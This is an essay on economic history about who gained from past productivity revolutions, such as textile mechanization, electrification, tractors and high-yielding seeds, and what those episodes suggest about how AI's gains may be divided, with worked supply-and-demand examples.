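# Who gained from past productivity revolutions, and what that suggests for AI

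## The historical episodes and how gains are measured

A productivity shock is a large, fairly fast rise in the output from given amounts of labour, land and capital. New machines, new sources of power and new crops have each caused one. The extra output has gone, in very different proportions, to five groups: the buyers of the product, the workers who make it, the owners of land and capital, the suppliers of the technology, and the state. Economic historians have long tried to work out those proportions for past shocks. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the question again.

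The evidence starts with four episodes: the mechanization of British textiles from about 1770 to 1850, the electrification of American factories between 1900 and 1930, the spread of tractors and harvesting machines in the twentieth century, and the Green Revolution in developing countries from the mid-1960s.

### Four episodes

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw fibre into yarn and weaving the yarn into fabric, and British industry mechanized them decades apart. A spinner at a hand wheel worked one spindle. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny (mid-1760s), Richard Arkwright's water-frame (later that decade) and Samuel Crompton's mule (about 1779) each let one person work many. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a hand spinner made about 8 hanks of yarn a day, each 840 yards long, and a worker on an early jenny about 26. By the early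 1830s a worker on power-assisted mules made about 828, because the machines had grown to some 300 spindles, ran faster and needed fewer people to mind them. The original inventions raised output per worker by a factor of three to six, and fifty years of improvements to them produced the rest of the hundredfold rise.

Other figures make the first step look far bigger. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, say that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of labour by hand, but only 300 hours by about 1795. The hand-spinning figure matches an estimate that Maw and colleagues criticize because it relies on the speed of Indian spinners making a very fine yarn, which nobody in Britain spun before the mule.

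Mechanization spread slowly from spinning to weaving. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but Acemoglu and Johnson count only 2,400 power looms in Britain in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, then at least 100,000 by 1833. Before power looms became common, cheap machine-spun yarn drew a great many people into weaving by hand at home. Cotton grew from about 1% of British GDP in the early 1780s to 7 or 8% in 1811–13. Many historians hold that wages lagged behind output per worker during these decades, a pattern they call Engels' pause.

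Steam provided about 80% of mechanical drive in American factories around 1900 (Devine 1983). An engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand along the shaft. Electricity's share of factory power rose from less than 10% in 1900 to almost 80% by 1930 (Damron 2025, *Gains from factory electrification*). At first, many owners kept the shafts and used electric motors to turn sections of them, which was called group drive. Under the later unit drive, each machine had its own motor, powered by wire. Builders could then put up light, single-storey factories with the machines in the order that material passed through them.

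For decades, electrification barely showed up in national productivity figures. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this lag in 1990, with the computer in mind, and David and Wright (2003) set out its causes in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. American manufacturing output, relative to the capital and labour that went into it, grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Owners had little reason to scrap serviceable plants laid out around shafts, and power from regional utilities became much cheaper only after 1914 to 1917. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) qualifies this account by showing that energy-intensive industries within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant were already pulling ahead by 1900. The national average rose slowly because most places had to wait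 for power, even though gains came quickly where it was available.

The tractor was the most important machine on farms. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* dates the first commercial gasoline models, which weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds, to 1902. Ford brought out a small, cheap tractor during the First World War, and in the mid-1920s International Harvester's Farmall could also work between rows of growing crops. Tractors made it practical to pull combines, which reap and thresh grain in one pass, across much of the Midwest. Corn pickers arrived in the 1920s and mechanical cotton pickers after the Second World War. By 1969 machines harvested about 96% of American cotton, according to Invention & Technology's *Old Red Cotton Picker*.

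In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) estimate that tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960. Farm horses and mules had been eating the produce of roughly 22% of harvested cropland, so the tractor freed land as well as labour. By 1960 it was saving at least 3.4 billion hours of work a year, the equivalent of about 1.7 million workers. Steckel and White estimate that 13 million people worked on American farms in 1910 and about 6 million a century later.

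The Green Revolution introduced new seeds that mainly raised output per acre, whereas the tractor mainly saved labour. Traditional wheat and rice plants grow tall and tend to topple when fertilizer makes their heads heavy. Breeders in Mexico and the Philippines produced short-stemmed plants that stayed upright and turned extra fertilizer into grain, and farmers in Asia and Latin America began to sow them widely from the mid-1960s. These plants and the improved crops that followed are called high-yielding varieties, or HYVs. They raised yields in the developing world by 44% between 1965 and 2010, according to the economic study *Two blades of grass*.

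### The five routes

Buyers gain when a cheaper process leads to a lower price. Economists measure their gain as consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Buyers' share of a cost saving depends on how the markup changes. The markup is the ratio of the price to the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose a yard of cloth costs 10 pence to make and sells for 12, a markup of 1.2. A new machine cuts the cost to 6 pence, and the price falls to 9. Buyers receive three of the four pence saved, even though the markup rises to 1.5.

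Workers receive the labour share, the part of the value of output that employers pay as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners. Some of that is what economists call rent, the income an owner receives because an asset is scarce, beyond what would keep it in use. If a landowner would keep a field under wheat for £10 a year but receives £25, the rent is £15. Suppliers of the technology, from loom makers to AI developers, gain through the markup on what they sell. The state gains through taxes or by owning part of the business.

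One person can be affected through several of these routes at once. A farmer with a small plot is both a worker and an owner, and weavers bought cloth as well as making it.

Which workers and owners do well depends a good deal on whether they supply a complement or a substitute. A complement is an input that becomes more valuable as the technology spreads, and a substitute is one that the technology replaces. Handloom weavers supplied a complement when spinning machines made yarn plentiful and weavers sought after, but a substitute once the power loom could do the weaving. Economists use the term displacement for machines taking over work that people did. The creation of new tasks, in which people have the advantage over machines, works against displacement. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) gives telephone operators and software designers as examples of such work.

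### The wage identity and the two tests

There are two ways to measure a real wage. The product wage, which matters to the employer, is pay divided by the price of what workers make, while the consumption wage, which matters to the worker, is pay divided by the price of what workers buy.

Simple accounting connects the two to the labour share. Write W for pay per worker, L for the number of workers, Q for the quantity they produce and P for its price. The labour share is then WL ÷ PQ. Multiply it by output per worker, Q ÷ L, and what remains is W ÷ P, the product wage. One more step, from the price of output to the price of workers' purchases, gives the consumption wage:

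consumption wage = labour share × output per worker × (price of output ÷ price of workers' purchases)

Suppose output per worker rises by 40%, the labour share falls from 60% to 54%, and the price of output falls by 5% relative to the price of what workers buy. The three terms change by factors of 1.40, 0.90 and 0.95, which multiply to 1.197. The consumption wage therefore rises by about 20%, even though workers' share of income falls relative to owners'. With the same changes in output and prices, the consumption wage would fall only if the labour share dropped below about 45%.

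The formula is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the change. It cannot explain why a labour share fell, but it does show which terms to investigate. In a single industry, the price term can outweigh the others. If the price of yarn halves relative to bread, a spinner on an unchanged labour share must make twice as much yarn to buy the same loaf. Across a whole economy, the price term usually stays closer to 1, because workers buy much of what they collectively produce.

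A gain can be broadly shared in an absolute or a relative sense. It passes the absolute test if the real incomes of poorer groups rise within about a decade, and the relative test if their share of income does not fall much. If the workers in the example are the poorer group and the change takes ten years, they easily pass the absolute test. Whether they pass the relative test is a matter of judgement, since six percent of the value of output has moved away from them. A similar mixture occurred in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, where Damron found that electrified factories paid higher average wages and that the labour share in them fell.

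Neither average pay nor the labour share measures exactly what the tests require. In those same North Carolina factories, the best-paid workers gained more than the worst-paid, so the average overstates how much the poor gained. The labour share means little for smallholders, because one family earns the wages, the profit and the rent. Pay can also rise because people work longer. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, argue that the modest wage gains of early industrial Britain may not have improved living standards at all, because they came with longer hours and life in cities with higher death rates.

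### What a handful of episodes can show

Four cases are very few, and they differ in almost everything else as well as in their technology. After 1920, American industrial pay was 50 to 70% higher relative to the general price level than it had been ten years earlier. Electrification was reaching its climax, but the supply of labour had also changed. David and Wright point out that European immigration had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, that the war blocked it, and that legislation then kept it from resuming. Scarcer labour would have pushed wages up with or without electricity. British factories electrified too, but their productivity grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, far below the American rate of the 1920s. Britain was losing its export markets and had an overvalued pound for part of that period.

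Differences in population growth and war also make the episodes hard to compare. In Britain, according to Vickers and Ziebarth, a growing population absorbed much of the early gain in productivity. In the Green Revolution, by contrast, *Two blades of grass* finds that higher yields reduced population growth. Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815. A comparison of Lancashire weavers' wages with Asian farmers' incomes therefore can't isolate the effect of looms, seeds or policy from these other differences.

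The four cases also pose a selection problem, because in all of them the technology spread and output eventually grew. Vickers and Ziebarth stress that none of the successful adjustments was inevitable, and they decline to draw a list of policies from them.

Comparisons within one revolution are more reliable. Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries that had used a lot of power before electrification with industries that had used little, and measured how the productivity gap between them changed in counties with and without hydropower nearby. This removes the effect of any war or new immigration law that hit both sets of counties alike. By 1920, productivity in the energy-intensive industries had grown about 10% faster, relative to the others, in counties near hydropower. They also found that employment grew along with productivity only where firms were small, a difference that national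 averages would hide. Damron used a simpler design, following 714 cotton mills as the electrified share rose from 5% to 83%, which let him control for each mill's fixed advantages.

Comparing counties gives better evidence about institutions than any comparison of steam with electricity, but it shows only who gained relative to whom. It doesn't show the benefit of a fall in cloth prices that reaches every county equally, and a worker who loses a job and leaves town is counted in another town's figures. Because counties share a national government, comparing them also reveals little about the effects of policies such as a national income tax. Studying those effects requires comparing countries or periods, where other differences can confound the results.

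AI raises the same difficulties. Kishtainy classes it with steam, electricity and computing as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy. He expects its full effects to take time because firms must reorganize around it. The American experience before 1919 is a good reason not to treat a small early effect on national productivity as a forecast of the eventual effect, but it is much weaker evidence that AI's gains will be divided as electricity's were.

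It is safer to compare AI with the past route by route. Evidence can settle whether competition among sellers drove down the price of an earlier machine, and whether it is driving down the price of AI. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, matter here because they limit what other suppliers can charge. They don't bear directly on whether a displaced worker can find another job nearby, and the history of weavers and cotton pickers is more useful for that question.

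## Buyers: when lower costs became lower prices

Sellers who compete for customers usually have to pass on part of a cost saving, but seldom all of it. Buyers' share of the saving depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which producers expand output when their return on each unit rises by 1% of the price. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%.

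Set the starting price at 100 and let a new technique cut the cost of every unit by k. If the price then falls by x, producers are still ahead by k − x on each unit, so they expand output by ε(k − x) percent. Buyers take ηx percent more. The price settles where the two are equal:

ε(k − x) = ηx, so x = kε ÷ (ε + η)

Suppose k is 30, ε is 0.6 and η is 0.3. A low η is expected for a staple food such as rice, since people don't eat much more of it when it gets cheaper. The price falls by 30 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9, which is 20, so buyers get two-thirds of the saving. A farmer who has adopted the technique saves 30 a unit but receives 20 less, and so keeps 10, while a farmer who hasn't adopted it still has the old costs and loses 20.

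This assumes that nearly all the output comes from adopters. If only half does, the average saving is 15, the price falls by 10, adopters keep 20 and the others lose 10. It also assumes competition. In a concentrated market, sellers may widen their markups instead of cutting prices. It suggests that buyers of manufactures should do better than buyers of crops when demand is similar, because owners can build more spinning mills within a few years, while farmers can't easily find more good rice land.

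### Cheap rice in Colombia

Colombian growers began sowing high-yielding rice in 1964. The new varieties suited irrigated land, and by 1974 they covered 99% of it. Upland growers, who relied on rain, had no comparable varieties. Scobie and Posada (1976), in *The Impact of High-Yielding Rice Varieties in Latin America*, estimated who had gained from the new rice.

To estimate what rice would have cost without the new seeds, they took irrigated yields from 1964–66, when almost everyone still grew an older variety, and adjusted them for each later year's weather. From these yields they calculated how much less rice would have reached the market, and they used the elasticities of demand and supply to estimate how much higher the price would have been. For demand they used 0.45, somewhat above the 0.31 average of the 53 estimates they had collected from other studies, and for supply 0.24. They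 then subtracted the cost of the research from each group's gains and divided the buyers' gain among income groups.

Between 1965–69 and 1970–74, the average farm price of rice, adjusted for inflation, fell by 28%, while the cost of producing a ton fell by 30%. At Bogotá wholesale prices, a kilogram of beans was worth 1.8 kilograms of rice in 1965 and 3.5 kilograms in 1974.

Households with incomes below 6,000 pesos a year gained 385 pesos, or 12.8% of their income. The gain was about 7% of income in the next group up, 3.5% in the one after that, and 0.1% among households above 84,000 pesos, who gained 135 pesos each. The poorer half of households received 14% of the country's income but more than 60% of the net benefits. *The Impact of Technical Change on Income Distribution* (Scobie and Posada, 1978), a later article by the same economists, also found that the poorest households gained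 disproportionately, both in money and relative to income.

Rich and poor Colombians all ate rice, and it was the largest single source of calories in the country's diet. When it became cheaper, a poor family's saving in pesos was therefore at least comparable to a rich family's, and was a much larger share of its income. The same applies to staples elsewhere. In Asia and Africa, the poorest third of people spent 60 to 80% of their income on food in the early 1980s, according to *Modern Varieties, International Agricultural Research, and the Poor* (Lipton and Longhurst, 1985). If food becomes 10% cheaper, a household that spends 70% of its income on food saves about 7% of its income, while one that spends 15% saves 1.5%. Taken alone, cheaper staples therefore help poor buyers both in absolute terms and relative to richer buyers.

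Growers did much worse. With a demand elasticity of 0.45, a 10% cut in price raises sales by only about 4.5%, so growers' total revenue falls. Scobie and Posada concluded that rice producers as a whole, including those on irrigated land, would have earned more without the new varieties. In the example above, which assumes the same saving on every unit, adopters keep 10 a unit. The Colombian model gives a harsher result because it assumes the seeds raise output by a percentage. This saves least on the rice that was already cheapest to grow, while the lower price applies to all of it. Renkow (1994), in *Technology, production environment, and household income*, cites the Colombian research as showing gains for growers who adopted, but the 1976 report doesn't support that for irrigated growers as a group.

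Small upland growers suffered most. They received the lower price with no extra yield to offset it, so part of what buyers gained was a transfer from them. Upland farms produced half of Colombia's rice in 1966 and 9% in 1975. These families were still the worst-hit group after counting what they saved on the rice they ate. There were only about 6,000 small upland producers in 1970, which is why the national totals look so favourable. Lipton and Longhurst point out that the equivalent group in India was far larger, with millions of poor people in Rajasthan and Madhya Pradesh selling small wheat surpluses at prices that the Punjab's harvests had pushed down.

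The calculation probably overstates the buyers' gain, because Scobie and Posada measured it at the farm gate and shop prices fell by less. Between 1965–67 and 1972–74, the farm price fell by about a third and the retail price by about a sixth. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because cheaper paddy (unmilled rice) does not make milling and transport cheaper. They estimated that the ratio of retail to farm price would have risen by 12% if the milling trade had been competitive, but it rose by 25%. They attributed the rest of the increase to a recurring cycle of investment in mills and found no sign that millers had made abnormal profits.

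The other, more important feature of the calculation is its assumption that without the new seeds Colombia would have imported no rice, however expensive rice became. Imports would have capped the price, so the seeds would have prevented a smaller increase.

### When the country trades

Colombia's rice market was almost closed to trade in those years. Before 1974 a tariff of 45 to 55% kept foreign rice out, and an overvalued currency made Colombian rice expensive abroad. In a country that trades freely, the formula gives almost the opposite answer. Domestic growers can sell as much as they like at the world price, displacing imports or adding to exports, so they face extremely elastic demand. If k stays at 30 and ε at 0.6 but η rises from 0.3 to 30, the price falls by about 0.6 instead of 20. Adopters then keep 29.4 a unit, while non-adopters' losses and buyers' gains are both close to zero.

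Renkow quantified this contrast with a model of Pakistan's wheat economy. The model raises yields by 13.8% only in the favoured farming areas and calculates the effect on household incomes through prices, wages and farm profits.

| Household | Change in income, closed market | Change in income, open market |
|---|---|---|
| Small farms, favoured areas | −0.2% | +5.3% |
| Large farms, favoured areas | −0.8% | +5.9% |
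| Large farms, marginal areas | −4.0% | +0.1% |
| Landless, favoured areas | +3.6% | +1.2% |
| Urban poor | +2.2% | 0.0% |

Even the farmers who got the better wheat end up slightly poorer in the closed version, as in Colombia, but they take most of the gain in the open version. Sanint and Rivas Ríos (2000) found a similar shift in projected benefits for Latin America. Consumers received 86% of the benefits in a closed economy, while producers received 48% once the model allowed exports.

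Farmers and buyers are also harder to tell apart in poor countries, because many farm families eat most of what they grow. Renkow therefore separates net buyers of food from net sellers. When the price falls, a smallholder who has to buy grain before the next harvest gains even without adopting the new seed, while a neighbour with a surplus to sell may lose.

The early studies may have been wrong to make buyers the main winners. North Carolina State University's *Distributional Effects of Technical Change*, a set of teaching notes, points out that the well-known work of the 1970s and 1980s all assumed closed markets, and says open markets are probably more realistic. Renkow also doubts the assumption, because almost every country trades staple grains and governments often fix the price anyway. A fixed price has the same effect as open trade, in that extra output can't push the price down.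 That changes only if the government gives way, perhaps because supporting a growing harvest has become too expensive.

But much of the older conclusion survives because, as Renkow points out, the world as a whole has nobody to trade with. When farmers in many countries adopt better seed, world supply grows and the world price falls. Renkow attributes the long decline in real wheat and rice prices largely to such technical progress. Buyers still benefit, though many of them live outside the country that paid for the research. The Colombian result is therefore a better guide to what the Green Revolution did for the world's food buyers than to what a single trading country could expect from its own innovation.

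### Did the extra grain reach the poor?

Lipton and Longhurst accept that cheaper grain was potentially the greatest benefit of the new varieties to poor people, but argue that much of this benefit did not reach them. India is their main example. They estimate that by the mid-1980s the new varieties were adding over 12 million tons of grain a year there. Yet the food available in India had barely outpaced population growth, because nearly all the extra grain had replaced imports or gone into stocks. Poor people lacked the money to buy more, so their diets hardly changed.

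This is a serious objection to any study that counts extra tons as extra meals. It is weaker as an argument that the poor gained nothing. The proper comparison is with an India that had the same population growth and the old seeds, so the poor could have gained a lot even if their diet stayed the same. Lipton and Longhurst themselves write that if Third World farmers had gone back to the cereal varieties of 1963–64, with everything else unchanged, tens of millions of people would have died of hunger within the year. They also accept that the extra output lowered world prices, which benefited large rice importers such as Indonesia.

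Lipton and Longhurst's second objection is that employers may capture most of the gain by cutting wages. When food gets cheaper, a labourer's pay buys more. If many others are looking for work, the employer can cut money wages until the labourer is roughly back at the old standard of living. Lipton and Longhurst offer this as a possibility that the price studies had left out, and they don't measure its size. The effect would be strongest where labour was plentiful and growing, as in much of South Asia. It would not apply to smallholders who bought food out of their own farm earnings.

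### Cochrane's treadmill

The formula compares two equilibria, one before the change and one after. In 1958 the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described what farmers go through between them as a treadmill. Hansen (2019) sets out the steps in *The agricultural treadmill*. A few farmers adopt a cheaper method while the price is still at its old level and, in the example, keep the full 30 a unit. Others see the profit and follow, so output grows and the price falls until adopters keep only 10. By then anyone still using the old method is losing 20 a unit and must adopt the new one or leave the market. Before long a newer method appears and the process starts again. Farmers have to keep adopting new methods just to hold their place, and the lasting gain goes to people who buy food.

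Many farmers keep farming when prices fall because their land, barns and farming skills are worth little in any other use, so supply stays high for years after profits have gone. When profits revive, newcomers can enter easily.

Ruttan (2002), in *Controversy About Agricultural Technology*, describes the same sequence in the Green Revolution. Early adopters made excess profits, which disappeared as the seeds spread and prices adjusted. The treadmill hurts the poor more than others only if they adopt late, and Ruttan found that they mostly did not. In 36 Asian villages studied by an international project, small farmers adopted the new rice even faster on average than large ones, and only one village showed a significant lag. American farmers did not all start on equal terms. Black farmers fell from 14% of US farm operators in 1920 to 4% in 1969. Hutchins and De Marinis (2025), in *King and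 Cochrane*, connect that decline to discriminatory policy on land, education and financial assistance, which farmers need to keep up.

Hansen reports two objections to Cochrane's treadmill theory. Demand for animal feed and biofuel keeps growing, so prices need not fall as Cochrane expected, and farm incomes have trailed other incomes even when demand grew faster than supply. Hansen's chart shows American wheat yields rising over the long run while the real price falls. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since Hansen counts at least 25 influences on food prices. Government price supports also softened the fall in prices for American farmers, who then bid up the price of land.

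### The price of AI and the prices of everything else

For buyers to gain from AI through lower prices, AI itself has to get cheaper, and the firms that use it then have to charge less for what they sell.

The first stage has been fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. The cheapest model that could do so cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments used to measure usage) in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, 2025) compared several tests and levels of performance and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Even a 9-fold annual decline is far faster than the fall in the price of Colombian rice.

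These figures track the price of a fixed level of capability, which is right for measuring technical progress but can mislead about what customers pay. Someone who always wants the newest model pays the newest model's price. Models that reason at length before answering also use many more tokens per question, so a bill can rise while the price per token falls. The steep declines benefit people who need only what older models could already do, and competition from open-weight models especially helps them.

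Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, estimated that Americans would need to be paid an average of about $98 to go without generative AI for a month. Multiplying that by some 82 million users and twelve months gives a consumer surplus of roughly $97 billion for 2024. Many of those users used free services, so their gain would hardly show up in sales figures.

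The method has a known bias as a measure of who gained. A well-off professional can hold out for a larger payment than a cleaner who finds the same tool equally useful, so a total in dollars gives more weight to the rich. The method also covers only people who use AI. Cheaper rice helped the poorest Colombians because they were already spending heavily on rice. Poor households do not spend a comparable share of their budgets on AI, and a family that had never bought a chatbot subscription would save nothing even if the price fell to zero.

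Poor households would gain far more from the second stage, but prices there would fall by less, because a saving on one input lowers the final price only in proportion to that input's share of the cost. Suppose office work and customer service account for 8% of the price of groceries and AI halves their cost. Groceries then become 4% cheaper, but only if competition forces shops to pass on the whole saving. The treadmill suggests this will take time, since the first firms to cut their costs can keep charging the old price until rivals catch up.

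Lower costs are even less likely to reduce rents, because the supply of homes is slow to change. Housing accounts for about two-fifths of spending by the poorest fifth of American households, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. With illustrative elasticities of 0.1 for supply and 0.5 for demand, rents would fall by only a sixth of any reduction in landlords' running costs. Consumer price indexes do not separate out AI's contribution, so a small effect on food prices or rents could have gone undetected, but the large and rapid fall in the price of AI is not evidence that there has been one.

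In 2026 AI also made some consumer goods more expensive. Data centres use large amounts of memory, as do phones and computers. New chip plants take years to build, so supply is almost fixed in the short run, and data-centre buyers outbid other customers for much of it. The same elasticities that determine how a cost saving is divided also determine how much the price rises. If new orders would raise total demand by d percent at the old price, the price rises by roughly d ÷ (ε + η) percent. With ε at 0.1 and η at 0.4, a 20% increase in demand would raise the price of memory by about 40%.

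Makers of phones and computers passed some of the higher memory cost on to buyers, and cheap phones go up most in percentage terms. An extra $20 of memory cost adds 13% to the price of a $150 phone, while a $1,000 phone with twice as much memory would go up by 4%. People who own a cheap phone and no computer also need that phone to use the free AI services they might have gained from. New plants should eventually ease the shortage, unless data-centre demand grows as fast as capacity.

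## Suppliers: how much inventors and sellers kept

An inventor profits most before anyone else can copy the invention. Suppose every mill makes a bale of yarn for 100, and one inventor finds a way to make it for 70. Until others have the method, the inventor can sell yarn at just under 100 a bale, or license the method to other mills for just under 30 a bale, and keep nearly the whole saving either way. If a rival develops a cruder version that costs 80, the price falls to 80 and the inventor's profit drops from nearly 30 to 10. If a rival copies the method exactly, the price falls to 70, the inventor's profit falls to zero, and buyers get the whole saving.

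Buyers can gain before imitation starts if the saving is very large. An inventor who can make the bale for 20 will probably charge well below 100, because the extra sales bring in more profit than a higher margin would. Economists call an innovation this large "drastic".

A patent delays imitation by making it illegal for a fixed term, though rivals can often design around it. Samuel Crompton never patented the spinning mule. He made it public in 1780 in return for subscriptions from manufacturers, which brought him very little. Scale protects a supplier whose product costs a lot to develop and little to reproduce. A newcomer has to pay for development again, knowing the established firm can cut its price almost to the cost of one more copy. The owner of a bottleneck, a step that everyone needs and few can supply, can gain without inventing anything, because when the other steps get cheaper,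 demand for the scarce one grows and its price rises.

### Nordhaus's two percent

The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how much American innovators as a group kept. His *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), summarized in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, covers businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the profits above the normal return on capital that firms earn by keeping part of the return from an innovation.

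No company reports such profits separately, so Nordhaus inferred them from figures for productivity and total profits. In simplified form, the reasoning starts from productivity growth, h, which gives the size of each year's cost saving. Innovators keep a fraction α of a new saving, and imitation then erodes what they keep at a rate of λ a year. If h is steady, the profits from all past innovations add up to

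Schumpeterian profits ÷ output = αh ÷ λ

With α at 7%, λ at 20% and h at 1.5%, innovators kept about half a percent of output. If they had kept much more, American firms would have earned noticeably more than the normal cost of capital. Nordhaus estimated that on average they earned only 0.19% a year above it, measured against the replacement cost of their capital.

The 7% is Nordhaus's estimate of what innovators keep at first, and the 20% is his judgement of how fast they lose it. Society goes on enjoying the saving after the profit has faded, so the innovators' share over an innovation's whole life is smaller than 7%. If future gains are discounted at a rate r, it is

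α × r ÷ (r + λ)

Nordhaus estimated 2.2%, which this formula gives when r is about 9%. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators had captured a tiny fraction of the social return. The alchemist fallacy is to overlook that learning to turn lead into gold would make gold cheap.

The result does not depend much on the guess about imitation. Halving λ to 10% raises the share to 3.3%, and cutting it to 5% raises it to 4.5%. A more serious problem is that measured productivity growth includes gains from public research, foreign ideas and practice on the job, which no American firm owned. If firms' own innovations produced only half the growth, firms kept about twice the estimated share of the gains from those innovations, which is still under 5%. Errors in the productivity figures probably make the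 estimated share too high, because official statistics miss some improvements in quality and so understate the social gain.

The 2.2% is also what firms kept after paying for their research, including researchers' salaries. It is an average across a few firms that kept a great deal and many that lost money, so a single company with a good patent or control of a bottleneck could still keep a very large share. The figure also doesn't show how the other 98% was divided between rich and poor households.

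### Seed that farmers could copy, and seed they couldn't

The Green Revolution's seed suppliers kept almost nothing. Wheat and rice pollinate themselves, so farmers could save part of the harvest, sow the same variety the next year and give some to neighbours. Governments and foundations paid the breeders in Mexico and the Philippines, whose institutes gave their seed to national programmes without charging royalties. A company that tried to sell a high-yielding variety at a high price would have been competing with the seed its own customers had saved. The makers of fertilizer, a complement to the new seed, were in a better position because farmers had to buy more of it every season.

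Thirty years later the American company Monsanto put a gene from a soil bacterium into cotton, so that the plant itself killed certain caterpillars. Farmers call the result Bt cotton. Monsanto held patents on the technology, charged growers a fee for each acre they planted and did not let them save the seed. Falck-Zepeda, Traxler and Nelson (2000), in *Surplus Distribution from the Introduction of a Biotechnology Innovation*, divided the gain from its first American season. They used the same kind of supply-and-demand calculation as the studies of rice, but added the monopoly profits of the firms that owned the technology. Traxler and Falck-Zepeda, in *Introduction Of Transgenic Cotton Varieties*, set out the figures for the first two seasons:

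| Group | Share, 1996 | Share, 1997 | $ million, 1996 | $ million, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monsanto | 21% | 35% | 49.8 | 67.1 |
| Seed companies | 5% | 9% | 13.1 | 17.7 |
| US farmers | 59% | 42% | 140.8 | 80.0 |
| US consumers | 9% | 7% | 21.6 | 14.0 |
| Rest of the world, net | 6% | 6% | 15.0 | 11.2 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 240.3 | 190.1 |

The suppliers together took about a quarter of the gain in the first year and 45% in the second. Monsanto's income grew while the total gain shrank. This may be because Monsanto charged by the acre, so its income depended on how much farmers planted, while the farmers' benefit depended on how bad the caterpillars were that summer. Cotton growers abroad, who received a lower world price and had no Bt seed, lost $21.6 million in 1996.

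Even though Monsanto held a patent, American farmers gained more from its seed than it did. USDA Economic Research Service's *Size and Distribution of Market Benefits From Adopting Biotech Crops* points to limits on what such a firm can charge. If it charges too much, fewer farmers adopt the seed and competitors have more reason to enter the market. Farmers also benefit by different amounts, so a fee low enough to attract a grower with few caterpillars leaves a large gain for a grower with many.

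For soybeans that tolerate weedkiller, Falck-Zepeda and colleagues estimated a world gain of $1,061.7 million in 1997, of which 76% went to US farmers and only 7% to Monsanto. Monsanto earned slightly more from soybeans than from cotton, although the total gain from soybeans was more than five times as large. These percentages are uncertain. The USDA Economic Research Service notes that studies of the seed surplus reach different results because they assume different elasticities, use different data for farm-level effects and treat the rest of the world differently.

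Monsanto's 35% share from Bt cotton is more comparable to Nordhaus's initial 7% than to his 2.2%. The 35% is for a single season under patent, while the 2.2% covers an innovation's whole life, including the decades after the patent expires. Monsanto's share is still five times the initial 7%, so a supplier can evidently keep several times the average while the law prevents copying.

### Electrified factories, large and small

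A firm that buys a new technology also sells its own products, and it can keep the savings instead of cutting its prices. Fiszbein and colleagues studied when American manufacturers kept the savings, using census figures from 1890 to 1940 for 142 industries in 134 urban areas.

Their method relies on two facts about early electricity. First, some industries needed much more power than others. In 1890, flour mills and ironworks used far more horsepower for each dollar of output than makers of clothing or fur goods. Second, electricity was cheap only near hydroelectric plants, because sending it a long way cost too much. Even in 1947, manufacturers more than 70 km from a plant paid about one cent more per kilowatt-hour, a difference equal to roughly half the average price.

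Suppose productivity in flour milling grew 25% more than in clothing in counties near a hydroelectric plant, and 14% more in counties far from one. The estimated effect of cheap electricity is the difference, 11 percentage points. Subtracting removes the effects of anything that helped a whole county, such as a good harbour, and of national trends in flour milling. The estimate would still be wrong if power companies had built their plants where industries that used a lot of power were about to grow quickly for some other reason. Fiszbein and colleagues think this unlikely because street lighting and trams were the main customers in many places, and because they found no clear advantage for power-intensive industries in 1880.

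Nearness to hydropower raised productivity more in industries that needed more power. By 1900, an industry a quarter of the way from the top in its need for power had gained about 4% in productivity from being near hydropower, relative to one a quarter of the way from the bottom. The gap grew to about 11% by 1920 and stayed at that level until 1940. The 1920 estimate is solid, but the 1900 estimate is much weaker, because it is barely larger than its standard error when the analysis allows for differences in 1890 productivity.

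The labour share fell in the industries that gained most, at least for a time. Fiszbein and colleagues write that the fall was statistically significant only in 1920, but their results table shows the significant fall in 1910, of about a sixth on the same scale. The estimates for 1900, 1920 and 1930 are also negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. More capital per worker and a shift towards lower-paid jobs probably contributed. The labour share in the whole American economy was rising in the early twentieth century, so the share in these industries was falling behind that in others, but workers in general were not losing share.

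To see whether competition mattered, Fiszbein and colleagues split their sample by average firm output in each industry and county in 1890. Where firms were small, cheap electricity led to large increases in output and employment. Where firms were large, output grew less and employment hardly grew; in 1900, employment was lower. The number of firms fell at first in the large-firm group and eventually rose in the small-firm group, so electricity seems to have made concentrated industries more concentrated.

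Measured productivity followed the opposite pattern. Value added per worker rose early where firms were large, but where firms were small it barely changed until 1930, because output and employment grew at about the same pace.

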